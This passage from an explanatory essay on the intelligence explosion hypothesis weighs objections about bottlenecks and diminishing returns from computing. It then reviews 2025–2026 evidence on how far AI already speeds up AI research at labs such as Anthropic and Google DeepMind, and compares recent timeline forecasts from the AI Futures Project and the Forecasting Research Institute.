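Thorstad also argues, following the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, that the steps that stay slow limit the whole process. He expects some part of AI development to be hard to speed up, especially where it depends on mines, factories and power plants. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise treats the gain as depending on how many research tasks AI can do, how well it does them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are.

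A single bottleneck could well prevent unlimited growth, but it is weaker evidence against a short burst of rapid progress, because research that ran ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Data may be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In programming and mathematics, AI systems can avoid this shortage by generating their own attempts and checking them, and much of AI research is similar to those fields. In biology, they may have to wait for slow and expensive real-world results.

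#### More computing, modest gains

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold in 50 years, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

How linear these gains look depends partly on the scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. A stronger reply is that the feedback doesn't require intelligence to grow in proportion to computing. In the *r* model, better software only has to reduce the computing needed to run each AI researcher, so Ord calls this a "labour explosion". But such an explosion depends on many copies working together productively, and experiments with teams of agents give reasons to doubt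 that they can.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, answer recent philosophical critics with their own growth model and evidence from machine learning. They conclude that the hypothesis still deserves serious attention, not that an explosion is likely. Thorstad's objections are strong against growth through many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against a year or two of rapid acceleration that then fades.

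### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In 2025 the gains from AI research by AI were still small. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1%.

AI has since taken over much more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

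If that 26% would otherwise have taken 26% of the staff's time, handing it over to AI makes the whole effort at most 1.35 times as fast, though AI help with the remaining work would add to this. AI can write a large share of the code and still speed up the work only modestly, because people may still spend their time deciding what to build and waiting for results.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) covers 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Language models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. This is good evidence that AI makes some days extraordinarily productive, though much of the work on a coding product is not research.

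Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This is hard to reconcile with Koray Kavukcuoglu's remark a month later that AI's help was a major factor in the company's recent gains, unless the effect grew quickly that autumn or he was counting help that had not yet shown up in the company's capability index.

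The strongest evidence of a speed-up is still METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had run 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI. But in an explosion the pace would keep rising, and this finding shows only one rise. In Chan and colleagues' model of full automation, the pace doubles in about nine and a half months and again in less than five. A second rise of that kind at Anthropic would be much better evidence of self-sustaining feedback than the first. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

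### Forecasts of what comes next

Chan and colleagues calculate that if the trend in METR's time horizons continues, AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

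An outside panel gave far later dates for a broad milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would happen this century, the median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

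Part of the difference comes from timing, because the panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The milestones also differ, since AI could take over AI research years before it mastered every office job. But the AI Futures Project expects little delay between the two, so there is still a real disagreement about how fast automation would spread from AI research to other work.

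Forecasts of this kind have been wrong in both directions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky's 1996 article put the singularity in 2021. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, which many forecasters now consider too cautious. The AI Futures Project changed its dates mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so its forecast depends heavily on whether that speed-up lasts and also occurs at other companies.
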